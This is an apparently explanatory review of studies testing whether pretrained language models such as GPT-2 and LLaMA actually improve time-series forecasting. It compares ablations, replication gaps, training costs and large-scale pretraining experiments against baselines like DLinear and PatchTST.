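*CALF* (2024) turns each channel's whole window into one token. GPT-2 therefore receives seven tokens on ETTh1 and 862 on Traffic, and its attention combines information across channels instead of across time steps. CALF uses two copies of GPT-2's first six layers. The first receives tokens that an attention layer has matched to word embeddings. The second receives the tokens without this step and makes the forecast. During training, extra penalties push the second copy's internal features and outputs towards those of the first.

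CALF trains the forecasting copy through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product BA of two thin, trainable matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix W has 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288.

Of the three forecasters, Time-LLM is the most similar to PatchTST. Both normalise each window, handle channels separately, cut them into patches (with the same formula for the number of patches) and end in a linear layer that takes all the patch vectors as input together. Time-LLM uses LLaMA and the steps that prepare its input in place of PatchTST's three transformer layers. OneFitsAll also has instance normalisation, patches and a linear output layer. CALF does not use patches or handle channels separately, and is closer to iTransformer.

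### The three ablations

Tan and colleagues built three reduced versions of each system. One removes the language model and passes the input tokens straight to the output layer. Another replaces the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaces it with a single transformer block. The replacement layers start from random weights and are trained along with the rest of the system.

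Without its language model, OneFitsAll is a linear forecaster, because its linear input layer is followed directly by a linear output layer, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. With instance normalisation, this is the normalised regression that Toner and Darlow analysed. Consistent with this, its average MSE is 0.245 on Weather and 0.439 on Traffic, close to DLinear's 0.246 and 0.434.

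GPT-2 improves on the linear version on Weather and Traffic, lowering the error to 0.226 and 0.420. But a single attention layer never trained on text does at least as well, with 0.226 and 0.415. The gain therefore seems to come from nonlinear processing between the input and output layers, which does not have to be a language model.

The ablation of Time-LLM apparently removed more than LLaMA. For ETTh1 at T = 96, Jin and colleagues count 6.39 million parameters in the full system, excluding the language model, but the ablated version has only 0.198 million. An output layer that turns 64 patches of 32 numbers each into 96 forecasts would need 196,608 weights, leaving few parameters for anything else. The mapping onto word embeddings was probably removed too. Removing it makes sense because it prepares patches for LLaMA, but the experiment then tests all the language-related parts together.

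The reduced versions also had a small advantage in tuning. The team ran the complete systems with their original code and settings, but changed the learning rate or increased the batch size for some of the reduced versions, which may well need different settings because they are smaller.

### How often the ablations won

Tan and colleagues compared each system with its three ablations on 13 datasets, using MSE and MAE averaged over the horizons, which makes 26 comparisons per system. They report that at least one of the three ablations had a lower error than the complete system in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

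Picking the best of the three ablations after seeing the scores gives them an advantage. If all four versions of a system were equally good, the one with the language model would come first about a quarter of the time, so an ablation would win about 19.5 of 26 comparisons by chance. The result for OneFitsAll is almost exactly this number. The next table, calculated from the team's averages, also counts each ablation's wins separately. Ties do not count as wins.

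| Complete system | Best of three ablations | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| CALF | 22 | 18 | 10 | 17 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Each ablation of Time-LLM beats the complete system in most comparisons. Two of the three CALF ablations also beat complete CALF in most comparisons. No ablation of OneFitsAll wins more than half of its comparisons, so these results show that GPT-2 adds no consistent benefit, but not that removing it helps.

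The 26 comparisons are also not independent, because the MSE and MAE on a dataset come from the same forecasts. CALF's four wins, for instance, are on both measures for two datasets, Weather and the taxi data. Many of the differences are tiny. On the four ETT datasets, CALF and its ablations have MSEs within 2 per cent of one another.

The team calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the average error on many random resamples of the results. On ETTh1 at T = 96, the interval for Time-LLM's MAE is 0.399 to 0.405, and without the language model it is 0.383 to 0.388. If the team resampled individual test windows, these intervals are too narrow, since neighbouring windows are nearly identical. They also don't measure how much the score would change if the model were retrained. On the Covid data, even these intervals are very wide. CALF's MSE is 0.163,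 with an interval from 0.005 to 0.373, so a lower error on that dataset is only weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### PAttn and the scores of DLinear and PatchTST

Because the ablations did so well, Tan and colleagues looked for the simplest design that would match the language-model systems. They propose PAttn, short for "patching and attention", as a low-compute baseline for new methods. PAttn is PatchTST with a single attention layer in place of the transformer encoder. It lacks the small networks that process each token, and it adds no position information. The order of the patches still affects the forecast because the output layer has separate weights for each patch position.

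For the larger datasets, Traffic and Electricity, the team recommends another simple model, LTrsf. Like CALF, it treats each channel as one token, but it has no language model and no matching with word embeddings.

The table below gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons. The DLinear and PatchTST averages come from the scores reported by Nie and colleagues. "Rerun" means that Tan's team itself trained the system.

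| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.423 | 0.357 | 0.246 | 0.434 | 0.166 |
| PatchTST/64 | 0.413 | 0.353 | 0.226 | 0.391 | 0.159 |
| Time-LLM, as published | 0.408 | 0.329 | 0.225 | 0.387 | 0.158 |
| Time-LLM, rerun | 0.417 | 0.356 | 0.243 | 0.421 | 0.164 |
| Rerun, no language model | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.243 | 0.428 | 0.171 |
| Rerun, one attention layer | 0.422 | 0.356 | 0.224 | 0.416 | 0.167 |
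| Rerun, one transformer block | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.226 | 0.416 | 0.161 |
| PAttn | 0.436 | 0.360 | 0.225 | 0.415 | 0.163 |
| LTrsf | 0.433 | 0.351 | 0.235 | 0.388 | 0.159 |

The input windows and the code differ between sources. DLinear used 336 steps, while PatchTST/64 and Time-LLM used 512. (PAttn's Traffic average uses an MSE of 0.448 at T = 720. Another table in the same paper has 0.418, which is probably a misprint.)

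Time-LLM's published scores are lower than PatchTST's on all five datasets, but mostly by very little. On Weather, the four scores behind each model's average add up to 0.902, so the 0.001 difference between the averages is only rounding. The lead is about 1 per cent or less on Electricity, Traffic and ETTh1, and 7 per cent on ETTm1.

The ranking changed when an outside team reran the original code. Time-LLM lost to PatchTST on all five datasets, by 7 to 8 per cent on Weather and Traffic, but still beat DLinear on all five, by at most 3 per cent.

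Time-LLM's rerun scores are worse than the published ones on all eight datasets in the original paper. Its error rose by 2 to 9 per cent on the five datasets in the table and by 41 per cent on ILI, where the MSE went from 1.435 to 2.017. Tan's team describes the replication as successful, which is generous in Time-LLM's case. The other two systems were much closer to their published results. CALF's scores were within about 1 per cent, and OneFitsAll's improved on five of eight datasets.

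The count of 26 out of 26 is less convincing because Time-LLM was the system the team reproduced least well. The best of its three ablations beats Time-LLM's published MSE on only two of eight datasets, ETTh1 and Weather. Comparing results from the same code is still fairer than comparing results across papers, since whatever lowered Time-LLM's accuracy in the rerun may have affected the ablations too.

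Two of the other simple models match Time-LLM's published results to within 0.001, LTrsf on Traffic and Electricity and PAttn on Weather. On ETTh1, the version without a language model does slightly better than the published system. ETTm1 is the only dataset in the table where Time-LLM is noticeably ahead of every model without a language model. This comparison again favors the simple models because it uses the best of several for each dataset, and no single one matches Time-LLM on every dataset.

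PAttn looks better by MAE than by MSE. On ETTh1, its average MAE is 0.420, lower than PatchTST/64's 0.434, but its MSE is higher. This might happen if the two models were trained to minimise different measures. Counting both measures, PAttn took 34 first or second places on the ETT, ILI and Weather datasets, while the three language-model systems together took 33.

Window length explains some of CALF's claimed advantage. *CALF* reports an MSE about 7 per cent below PatchTST's when every model is given 96 input steps. But with their longer windows, DLinear and PatchTST/64 both beat CALF's published scores on all five datasets in the table. On ETTm1, for example, DLinear has an MSE of 0.357 and CALF has 0.395. *CALF* also reports an MSE of 0.541 on Traffic from rerunning Time-LLM with 96 input steps and a six-layer GPT-2. Time-LLM's MSE on Traffic is therefore 0.387, 0.421 or 0.541, depending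 on the paper.

Whether baselines are copied or rerun also affects comparisons between the language-model systems. Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 12 per cent for Time-LLM over OneFitsAll. They list OneFitsAll's MSE on ETTh1 as 0.465, but Tan's team reports that the original paper gave 0.427. With the lower figure, Time-LLM's lead on that dataset shrinks from 12 to 4 per cent.

### What the pretrained weights contribute

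A large network might help a forecaster simply because it is large, whatever its weights. To test the effect of pretraining on text, Tan and colleagues compared four versions of CALF. The language model's weights were either pretrained or random, and were then either trained on the series or frozen. Across eight datasets and two error measures, the version with random weights trained on the series had the best score eight times. The frozen pretrained version was best five times, the pretrained version trained with adapters three times, and the frozen random version never.

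Between the two trained versions, the random network does better nine times and the pretrained one seven. On Electricity, the random network has an MSE of 0.167, compared with 0.176 for the pretrained one. On ETTm1, the pretrained network has the lower MSE, 0.396 compared with 0.401. The comparison is not quite equal, because the team trained the random network from scratch but trained only the adapters and position information in the pretrained one.

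Pretraining appears to help slightly when the weights are frozen. The frozen network with GPT-2's pretrained weights has a lower error than the one with random weights in 14 of 16 comparisons, and loses only on ILI. Its MSE is up to 3 per cent lower. This advantage may not come from language, since weights from any successful training might pass information along better than random ones. The advantage disappears when the weights can be trained.

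The team also shuffled the input, as Zeng and colleagues had done with older transformers. If language models' skill at using word order carried over to numbers, shuffling should hurt the complete systems more than the ablations, but in general it did not. On Electricity, shuffling the whole window raised Time-LLM's error by 212 per cent and its ablations' errors by 221 to 241 per cent. On ILI, one of the exceptions, Time-LLM's error rose by 99 per cent and its ablations' errors by 73 to 77 per cent, but ILI has very few test windows.

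These results show that the forecasters can use order without a language model, but they are weaker evidence about how the language model itself handles order. In CALF, a linear layer turns each channel's history into one vector before GPT-2 receives it, so shuffling the time steps tests the input layer. In the other two systems, shuffling every value destroys the pattern inside each patch as well as the order of the patches.

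Swapping the two halves of the window leaves most patches intact, but its effect depends on the window length. On ETTh1, the swap raised CALF's error by 6 per cent and Time-LLM's by 80 per cent. Each half of CALF's 96-hour window lasts two full days, so the daily cycle stays in phase, as it did in Zeng's test. Each half of Time-LLM's window lasts ten days and 16 hours, so the swap puts the cycle out of phase. The errors of Time-LLM's ablations, which use the same window, rose by 89 to 92 per cent.

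### Training on a tenth of the data

Pretraining ought to help most when the model has few examples to learn from. Jin and colleagues trained models on the first 10 per cent of each training period and reported an MSE more than 8 per cent below PatchTST's on average.

Tan and colleagues ran the ablations on the same amount of data. For CALF, removing the language model lowered the error in 12 of 14 comparisons. The improvement was under 2 per cent on the ETT datasets but larger on Traffic, where the MSE fell from 0.571 to 0.517. The same ablation had the lower error in all 12 comparisons, so the result does not come from choosing the best of three ablations each time.

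The team copied the complete Time-LLM system's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it. Time-LLM had the lower error in seven comparisons and the version without a language model in six, with one tie. Time-LLM did best against that version on ETTh1 (0.555 against 0.621) and ETTh2 (0.371 against 0.407). Its published scores on the full data were better than the rerun scores, so copying probably favoured Time-LLM here as well.

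The version without a language model also beats the PatchTST scores in Jin's few-shot table on six of seven datasets. On ETTm1, for example, its MSE is 0.393, compared with 0.501 for PatchTST. Much of the advantage over PatchTST with little data therefore does not depend on LLaMA. One reason may be that a small, nearly linear model has fewer weights to fit and overfits less.

### The cost of the language model

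Freezing a language model saves less computation than one might expect, because every training example still has to pass through all its layers, and gradients have to pass back through them to reach the input layers. The table shows the total training time in minutes that Tan's team measured at T = 96.

| System | ETTh1, complete | ETTh1, ablations | Weather, complete | Weather, ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
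| Time-LLM | 181 | 0.84–1.41 | 3,003 | 1.91–2.38 |
| OneFitsAll | 7.36 | 0.27–0.70 | 152 | 16–24 |
| CALF | 3.28 | 0.35–0.40 | 12 | 1.89–2.32 |

On Weather, Time-LLM has 6,642 million parameters and takes 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, to train for one horizon. Its ablations have between 0.198 and 0.336 million parameters, take about two minutes to train, and are at least as accurate.

Tan and colleagues say that such forecasters need "orders of magnitude more compute" than their ablations. This is true of Time-LLM, but the increase is much smaller, though still large, for the two systems based on GPT-2, OneFitsAll and CALF, which take about 5 to 27 times as long to train completely. The differences are smaller when the trained systems make forecasts. On average, Time-LLM takes 28.2 times as long per example as its ablations, OneFitsAll 2.3 times and CALF 1.2 times.

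Jin and colleagues had also timed training with and without LLaMA. On ETTh1 at T = 96, a step took 0.517 seconds with the language model and 0.046 without it, a ratio of about 11. The ratio in Tan's totals is much larger, probably because Tan also removed other parts and used larger batches. The Time-LLM paper reports the speed and memory use of the version without a language model, but not its accuracy.

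### Limits and replies

Tan and colleagues name two limits of their study and do not claim that language models can never help with time series. The study covers only forecasting, not tasks such as classifying series or answering questions about them. It also uses only evenly spaced measurements, which excludes records such as online purchases. They expect language models to be more useful where text and numbers have to be interpreted together.

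*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* acknowledges that the published language-model systems are slightly ahead of the other methods in its overall comparison, but argues that the language model does not cause this lead. One objection is that the standard datasets are too small to reveal what a pretrained backbone can contribute. Larger experiments have since examined this possibility.

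None of the makers of the three systems appears to have published a direct reply, but the original papers contain some evidence in their favor. Jin and colleagues compared backbones of different sizes and found that the full LLaMA did best. On ETTh1 at T = 96, the MSE was 0.362 with all 32 layers, 0.389 with the first eight and 0.394 with six layers of GPT-2. They took this as a sign that larger language models make better forecasters. Removing the written prompt raised the MSE to 0.398.

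But Tan's version without any language model or prompt scored 0.360 in the same setting. If the accuracy came from LLaMA's knowledge, removing the whole model should reduce accuracy more than removing three quarters of its layers. More likely, a smaller frozen network can interfere with the trained layers without adding anything useful. The scores come from different code, so the comparison is only suggestive.

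*CALF* defends the general approach differently, arguing that earlier systems did badly because their numerical tokens did not resemble word embeddings. CALF's second copy of GPT-2 and its extra penalties are meant to correct this. If the correction had made GPT-2's knowledge usable, removing GPT-2 should have hurt CALF more than it hurt OneFitsAll, which makes no such attempt. The counts of wins suggest that it hurt CALF less. A follow-up study, *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024), also attributes the performance of such systems to the structure of the data rather than to any meaningful alignment with the language model.

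These ablations did not test one of Time-LLM's main claims. Jin's team trained models on one ETT dataset and tested them on another without further training. On average, Time-LLM's MSE was more than 14 per cent lower than the next-best model's. With training on ETTm2 and testing on ETTm1, Time-LLM's MSE was 0.414 and PatchTST's was 0.568. Tan's team did not repeat this experiment, so it is unclear whether Time-LLM would transfer as well without LLaMA.

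## Two larger tests of the text-pretrained backbone

Tan and colleagues trained each forecaster on a single small dataset and tested it on a later part of the same dataset. Two teams have since objected that such a test is weak evidence about the backbone. The input and output layers train on the same kind of data they will later forecast, and they may learn all the patterns in a small dataset by themselves. Removing the backbone then doesn't make the forecasts less accurate, even if the backbone would have helped on other data.

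Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, and Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, both start from this objection and train on far more data. Zhang's team finds that a backbone pretrained on text has limited value for forecasting. Qiu's team concludes the opposite, saying its results "overturn prior negative assessments".

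### The objection to small datasets

To support the objection, Zhang and colleagues built three networks with GPT-2's 12-layer design. One kept the weights GPT-2 had learned from text. Another had diagonal weight matrices and no biases, so it passed its input through almost unchanged. The third had been pretrained on a large collection of time series. They froze all three and trained new input and output layers for each of several public datasets. The three networks forecast about equally well.

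The weights of the network pretrained on time series should contain knowledge that helps with forecasting, yet they gave it no visible advantage. A test that cannot detect knowledge of time series is unlikely to detect anything useful learned from text. This weakens any general conclusion drawn from Tan's ablations, but it doesn't change the practical conclusion that someone forecasting the next values of a dataset this size gains nothing from adding GPT-2.

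Zhang's team compared OneFitsAll and Time-LLM with PatchTST on public datasets of different sizes. The two language-model systems fell further behind PatchTST as the datasets grew, the opposite of what we would expect if small datasets were hiding the backbone's contribution. Two other models, which contain no language model, did not fall further behind. The team attributes the widening gap to underfitting, because the language-model systems train few parameters outside the frozen backbone.

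Testing on a dataset not used for training does not solve the problem if the training dataset is small. The team trained input and output layers around a frozen backbone on one dataset at a time and tested each version on ETTh1. The MSE was 0.368 after training on Electricity, 0.541 after ETTm1, 0.714 after Weather and 1.079 after Exchange-Rate. The backbone was the same each time, so the differences come from the trained layers.

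Electricity was better preparation for ETTh1 than ETTm1 was, probably because Electricity and ETTh1 are both hourly. ETTm1's readings come from the same electrical transformer as ETTh1's, but every 15 minutes. A zero-shot score from a single pair of datasets therefore depends heavily on how well the two match. This also applies to Time-LLM's good results when Jin's team trained it on one ETT dataset and tested it on another.

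### Text weights against 100 million series samples

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 100 million samples from UTSD, a public collection of time series from energy, health, nature and other fields. They excluded the datasets used for testing. The models take 672 steps as input, split into seven patches of 96, and predict the next patch, which covers the whole horizon when T = 96.

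The team trained three versions of this model:

- **Frozen GPT-2** keeps the text weights, and only the input and output layers train on the series.
- **Retrained backbone** takes over those input and output layers, freezes them and trains a new backbone from random weights.
- **All trained** starts every part from random weights and trains them together.

The table gives the zero-shot MSE at T = 96 and includes two more models that the team trained on the same data. One has the near-identity backbone from the earlier experiment. The other replaces GPT-2's 12 layers with a single trained linear layer and reduces each token from 768 numbers to 32.

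| Dataset | Frozen GPT-2 | Retrained backbone | All trained | Near-identity backbone | One linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.802 | n/a |
| ETTh2 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.381 | 0.271 |
| ETTm1 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.434 | 0.745 | n/a |
| ETTm2 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.323 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.508 | 1.508 | 0.708 |
| Electricity | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.198 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
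| Exchange-Rate | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.553 | 0.205 |

Training the whole model on time series gave a lower error than frozen GPT-2 on all seven datasets, by 25 per cent on Electricity but only 1 per cent on ETTh2. The retrained backbone had a lower error than frozen GPT-2 on five, even though its input and output layers had been fitted to GPT-2. The team also tested the three versions on a larger public benchmark, where they ranked in the same order.

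These comparisons show that pretraining on text prepares a model for forecasting less well than pretraining on 100 million samples of time series, but not whether it is better than no pretraining. Zhang's team concludes that GPT-2 has some ability to model series because frozen GPT-2 did far better than the near-identity backbone. But the near-identity backbone is a poor substitute for having no backbone, because the model with one linear layer did much better than it. That small model also beat frozen GPT-2 on three of the five datasets where the team tested it, including Electricity. GPT-2 had the lower error on Traffic and Exchange-Rate.

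The team also measured GPT-2's value in training data by retraining the backbone on increasing numbers of samples until it matched frozen GPT-2. This took roughly 15 to 50 million samples, depending on the dataset. They consider this small for such a large network, but it is more than any single standard dataset provides. The training part of Traffic, the largest, contains about 10 million windows of this length, counting each channel separately. GPT-2 could therefore save real effort for someone without a large collection of series, but such collections and models already trained on them are publicly available.

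Weights pretrained on text might also be a good starting point for further training. To test this, the team trained GPT-2's pretrained backbone on the series and compared it with the backbone that started from random weights. The random start gave slightly lower error on five of seven datasets, and no difference exceeded about 3 per cent. With this much data, text pretraining gave no measurable benefit.

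Larger language models did not help overall. With the backbone frozen, Meta's LLaMA3-8B had a lower error than GPT-2 on ETTm1 (0.501 against 0.542) and Traffic (0.617 against 0.639), but a higher error on the other five datasets. Their average errors differ by less than 1 per cent, although LLaMA3-8B has more than 60 times as many parameters. Jin and colleagues had reported that LLaMA clearly outperformed GPT-2 on ETTh1, but Zhang's team found it slightly worse on that dataset.

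### The case for language models

Qiu and colleagues collected 62 public datasets with more than 8 billion observations in total. They trained on 55 and held out the other seven. They also set aside test periods in ten of the 55, including eight of the nine standard datasets (all but ILI), so the model had trained on earlier parts of these series. A single model forecasts all the datasets. It uses all 12 layers of GPT-2, whereas OneFitsAll and CALF use six.

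The model reads 512 steps in patches of 32. It also receives a written prompt that describes the dataset and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the window. The team tested two ways of connecting the series to GPT-2:

- In the aligned design, an attention layer rebuilds each patch from a reduced set of GPT-2's word embeddings, much as Time-LLM does. GPT-2 stays frozen.
- In the fine-tuned design, the patches skip this step, and training adjusts GPT-2's own weights.

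The next table shows how removing GPT-2 from the aligned design affected its errors, averaged over the four usual horizons. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which the model could send each patch through GPT-2 or past it.

| Dataset | Held out | MSE with GPT-2 | MSE without GPT-2 | Patches sent through GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | no | 0.447 | 0.438 | 17% |
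| ETTh2 | no | 0.348 | 0.363 | 64% |
| ETTm1 | no | 0.353 | 0.328 | 19% |
| ETTm2 | no | 0.252 | 0.271 | 73% |
| Weather | no | 0.225 | 0.240 | 62% |
| Traffic | no | 0.401 | 0.377 | 21% |
| Exchange-Rate | no | 0.332 | 0.385 | 70% |
| Electricity | no | 0.168 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Covid | no | 1.383 | 1.539 | 68% |
| NN (cash withdrawals) | no | 0.804 | 0.828 | 59% |
| Wind | yes | 1.015 | 1.447 | 66% |
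| Solar | yes | 0.228 | 0.287 | 69% |
| AQShunyi (air quality) | yes | 0.612 | 0.638 | 84% |
| CzenLan (sap flow in plants) | yes | 0.274 | 0.311 | 71% |
| ZafNoo (sap flow in plants) | yes | 0.547 | 0.512 | 78% |
| NASDAQ (shares) | yes | 0.735 | 1.854 | 65% |
| PEMS (road traffic) | yes | 0.256 | 0.275 | 75% |

GPT-2 lowered the error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven held-out ones. Removing GPT-2 lowered the error by 2 per cent on ETTh1, about 6 per cent on Traffic and Electricity, and 7 per cent on ETTm1. Lower error on 12 of 17 datasets suggests that GPT-2 helps, but the result is not statistically significant on a sign test (p = 0.14), and the team used only one random seed.

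The average error on the held-out datasets falls from 0.761 to 0.524 with GPT-2, but NASDAQ and Wind account for 94 per cent of that drop. On the other five datasets, the average error is only 5 per cent lower. NASDAQ has 1,244 time steps, enough for only 13 heavily overlapping windows with 512 steps of input and a horizon of 720.

The win on NN, one of the six on familiar data, is hard to interpret. The paper lists 791 daily values for this dataset, too few for a single window of 512 days followed by a horizon of 336, yet it reports errors at horizons of 336 and 720 days. Either the team shortened or padded the windows, or the listed length is wrong.

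### Distribution shift and the routing experiment

Qiu and colleagues found that distribution shift, a change over time in a series' typical values, predicts where GPT-2 helps. To measure it, they set several levels between the series' lowest and highest values, find the median of the times when the series is above each level, and combine these medians into one number. If a series drifts upwards, the medians for the high levels fall near the end.

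By this measure, GPT-2 helped on the six familiar datasets with a strong shift and hurt on the four without one. The team considered five properties and only ten datasets, so a good match could arise by chance. But they also generated artificial series with controlled amounts of shift, and the pretrained model's advantage grew with the shift.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they added an artificial trend to the Electricity dataset. With a weak trend, frozen GPT-2 had an MSE of 0.267, compared with 0.205 for the model trained entirely on time series. With the strongest trend, GPT-2 had the lower MSE, 0.368 compared with 0.428.

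They argue that a model with less effective capacity relies on a shorter stretch of recent history, which is safer when older values have become misleading. This explanation doesn't involve text. The model with one linear layer scored well on ETTh2 and ETTm2, which both shift strongly, and that fits their argument. But in Qiu's ablation, the simpler model without GPT-2 did worse on those datasets, so low capacity can't be the whole explanation.

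In the routing experiment, Qiu's team added a small network, the router, that selects which patches go through GPT-2. A yes-or-no choice normally blocks gradient descent, since a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged. The team trained the router with a smooth approximation of the choice and added random noise so that patches would take both routes. A penalty pushed the overall share of patches sent through GPT-2 towards one half, so the average share means little and the differences between datasets are more informative.

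On the familiar datasets, these differences match the ablation. The router sent at least 59 per cent of patches through GPT-2 where GPT-2 had lowered the error, and at most 21 per cent elsewhere. Among the held-out datasets, ZafNoo is an exception, because the router sent 78 per cent of its patches through GPT-2 although the model without GPT-2 forecast it better.

The team presents the routing as direct evidence for the value of language models, but the router mostly selected a trained transformer, whether or not it had been trained on text. When the team replaced GPT-2's weights with random, frozen ones, the share routed through the model on held-out datasets fell to between 14 and 26 per cent. But a frozen random network scrambles its input, so a low share is unsurprising. In the fine-tuned design, where random weights could learn from the series, the average share on held-out data was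 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for pretrained weights.

### How much the prompt contributes

Removing GPT-2 also removes the prompt, because no other part of the system can process it. Qiu and colleagues also report a test that keeps GPT-2 but drops the prompt. Combining its results with those of the ablation gives these average errors for the aligned design.

| Version | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
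|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with prompt | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| GPT-2 without prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 |
| No GPT-2 and no prompt | 0.493 | 0.761 |

On these averages, the prompt accounts for about 63 per cent of the improvement on held-out datasets and more than three quarters on familiar ones. The paper does not make clear whether the team retrained the model without prompts. If they only removed the prompts at test time, some of the loss of accuracy would come from giving the model a kind of input it had not trained on.

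The prompt may help because it describes the data in words, which would be a use for a language model. Or it may help only because it includes the window's minimum, maximum and median, which could restore the level and scale that instance normalisation removes from the patches. A small network could use these numbers without any knowledge of English. Qiu's team did not test a version without GPT-2 that receives the three statistics directly, so the ablation cannot separate the two explanations.

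### The disagreement over word embeddings

The two studies conflict most over whether to map a series onto word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model should work best on inputs that resemble words. When they plotted their patch vectors next to GPT-2's vocabulary, the two barely overlapped. They then added Time-LLM's attention layer, which rebuilt each patch from 1,000 vocabulary items, and repeated the large-scale training. The patches moved into the vocabulary's region, but the zero-shot error rose on all seven datasets, including from 0.263 to 0.896 on Electricity and from 0.639 to 1.465 on Traffic.

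They also tried replacing each patch with the single most similar vocabulary item. This produced strings of unrelated letters and word fragments, and the errors were slightly higher still, at 0.918 on Electricity and 1.502 on Traffic.

These scores are so bad that the training may have failed. They almost equal those of the near-identity backbone, 0.921 and 1.508, and the three models are similarly close on the other five datasets. They are also near what a constant forecast at the mean would score. On a series with a strong daily cycle, that forecast has about half the squared error of repeating the last value. Zeng and colleagues' last-value scores were 1.588 on Electricity and 2.723 on Traffic, so forecasting the mean would score about 0.79 and 1.36. All three models may have learned to forecast little more than a constant level. If so, these mappings lost the information in the patches,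 but other mappings might keep it.

Qiu and colleagues recommend the mapping because their aligned design had a lower average MSE than the fine-tuned one on 15 of 17 datasets. But the aligned design also keeps GPT-2 frozen, so the mapping is not the only difference between the two. The team did not report results for a frozen GPT-2 without the mapping, which is the comparison Zhang's team made.

With GPT-2 removed, the aligned design still had lower error than the unaligned one on 16 of 17 datasets, for example 0.158 against 0.181 on Electricity. Removing both GPT-2 and the mapping would have made the two designs identical, so the aligned one probably kept the attention layer that performs the mapping. That layer therefore seems to help even when no language model follows it, perhaps because it adds trainable capacity. If so, its success in the full system is weak evidence that GPT-2 processes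 the patches better when they are mapped to words.

Several other differences could contribute to the opposite results. Only Qiu's model receives prompts. Qiu's patches are a third as long as Zhang's, so GPT-2 has more tokens to relate to one another. Qiu's team also trained on earlier parts of ten of its test datasets, while all of Zhang's main tests are zero-shot. Qiu and colleagues criticise Zhang's team for relying mainly on data similar to the training data, but this criticism does not fit the published version of Zhang's work.

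The choice of comparison models matters too. Zhang's team retrained small versions of three time-series foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and Timer, on the same 100 million samples. Each beat frozen GPT-2 on at least five of the seven datasets. Qiu's team used published versions, trained on other data, of Chronos, Moirai and a third foundation model, UniTS. The aligned system beat all three on five of the seven held-out datasets. It still did so on three datasets without GPT-2, so part of its lead comes from the training data or the rest of the system.

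Qiu's fine-tuned design is a fairer test of text pretraining because it trains both the pretrained and the randomly initialized weights on the time series. The pretrained version had the lower MSE on 12 of 17 datasets. Its average error on the held-out datasets was 10 per cent lower, or 2 per cent lower with the Wind dataset excluded. Zhang's team found no benefit from pretraining in a similar comparison, but they kept the input and output layers frozen and gave the model no text.

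Both teams agree that a larger backbone does not reliably help. Qiu's team replaced GPT-2 with two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Both did slightly worse than GPT-2 in the aligned design and slightly better in the fine-tuned design, where the smaller Qwen-3 model had the lowest error. However, keeping only half of the backbone's layers reduced accuracy, which supports the team's criticism of earlier systems that used a truncated GPT-2.

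### DLinear and PatchTST beside these results

Neither study includes DLinear or PatchTST in its main comparison. Zhang and colleagues use PatchTST only in the experiment on dataset size, as the reference for earlier systems. Qiu and colleagues borrow PatchTST's patches and channel independence but report no scores for it or DLinear.

Published averages allow a rough comparison over the same four horizons. Qiu's aligned system scores 0.168 on Electricity and 0.447 on ETTh1, while DLinear scores 0.166 and 0.423. Qiu's system is one model for 55 datasets, whereas DLinear trains on each dataset separately. This could favour either, since the joint model has more training data but cannot specialise. When Qiu's system is also trained on single datasets, which removes this difference, it averages 0.166 on Electricity and 0.449 on ETTh1, so it ties with DLinear on Electricity and does worse on ETTh1.

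The joint model scores 0.348 on ETTh2, much better than DLinear's 0.431, but NLinear scores 0.343, so normalisation is enough to explain the lead. On Weather, the joint model scores 0.225, against 0.246 for DLinear and 0.226 for the 64-patch version of PatchTST. The version without GPT-2 has the strongest results on familiar data, averaging 0.377 on Traffic and 0.158 on Electricity, compared with 0.391 and 0.159 for PatchTST. Training on many datasets may therefore help even where the language model does not.

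Zhang's zero-shot scores are well behind those of models trained on the target dataset. At T = 96 on Electricity, the model trained entirely on time series scores 0.198, while DLinear scored 0.140 in its original paper. After further training on a tenth of the Electricity data, Zhang's model reaches 0.154, and frozen GPT-2 with retrained input and output layers reaches 0.180. These models are useful when the target dataset has little or no history, but a linear layer is harder to beat when a full training set is available.

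### Other tests of text pretraining

Several other experiments compare text-pretrained weights with random ones, and they disagree about how long an advantage lasts. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained Google's T5 language model on LOTSA, a large collection of time series. Across three random seeds, the text-pretrained versions kept improving after the randomly initialized ones had levelled off. The researchers concluded that no amount of extra data would close the gap. A version of T5 further trained to follow instructions did worse than the plain one, although it is better at language tasks.

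In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025) sorted values into numbered bins and trained a Qwen-3 model to predict the next bin. Text-pretrained weights gave a lower error in seven of the nine ways they tried of scaling and binning the values, by 2 to 10 per cent. The choice of bins mattered much more, since the pretrained model's error ranged from 2.34 to 4.87.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers weakens the claim that the gap is permanent. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen-3 model that started with text-pretrained weights learned much faster than one that started with random weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, the randomly initialized model needed nearly seven times as many steps to reach the same error. But by step 4,096, after about half a million training windows,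 the two models had similar errors. The main text says the pretrained models reached a lower error, but the appendix concludes that text pretraining speeds up training "rather than alter the final solution".

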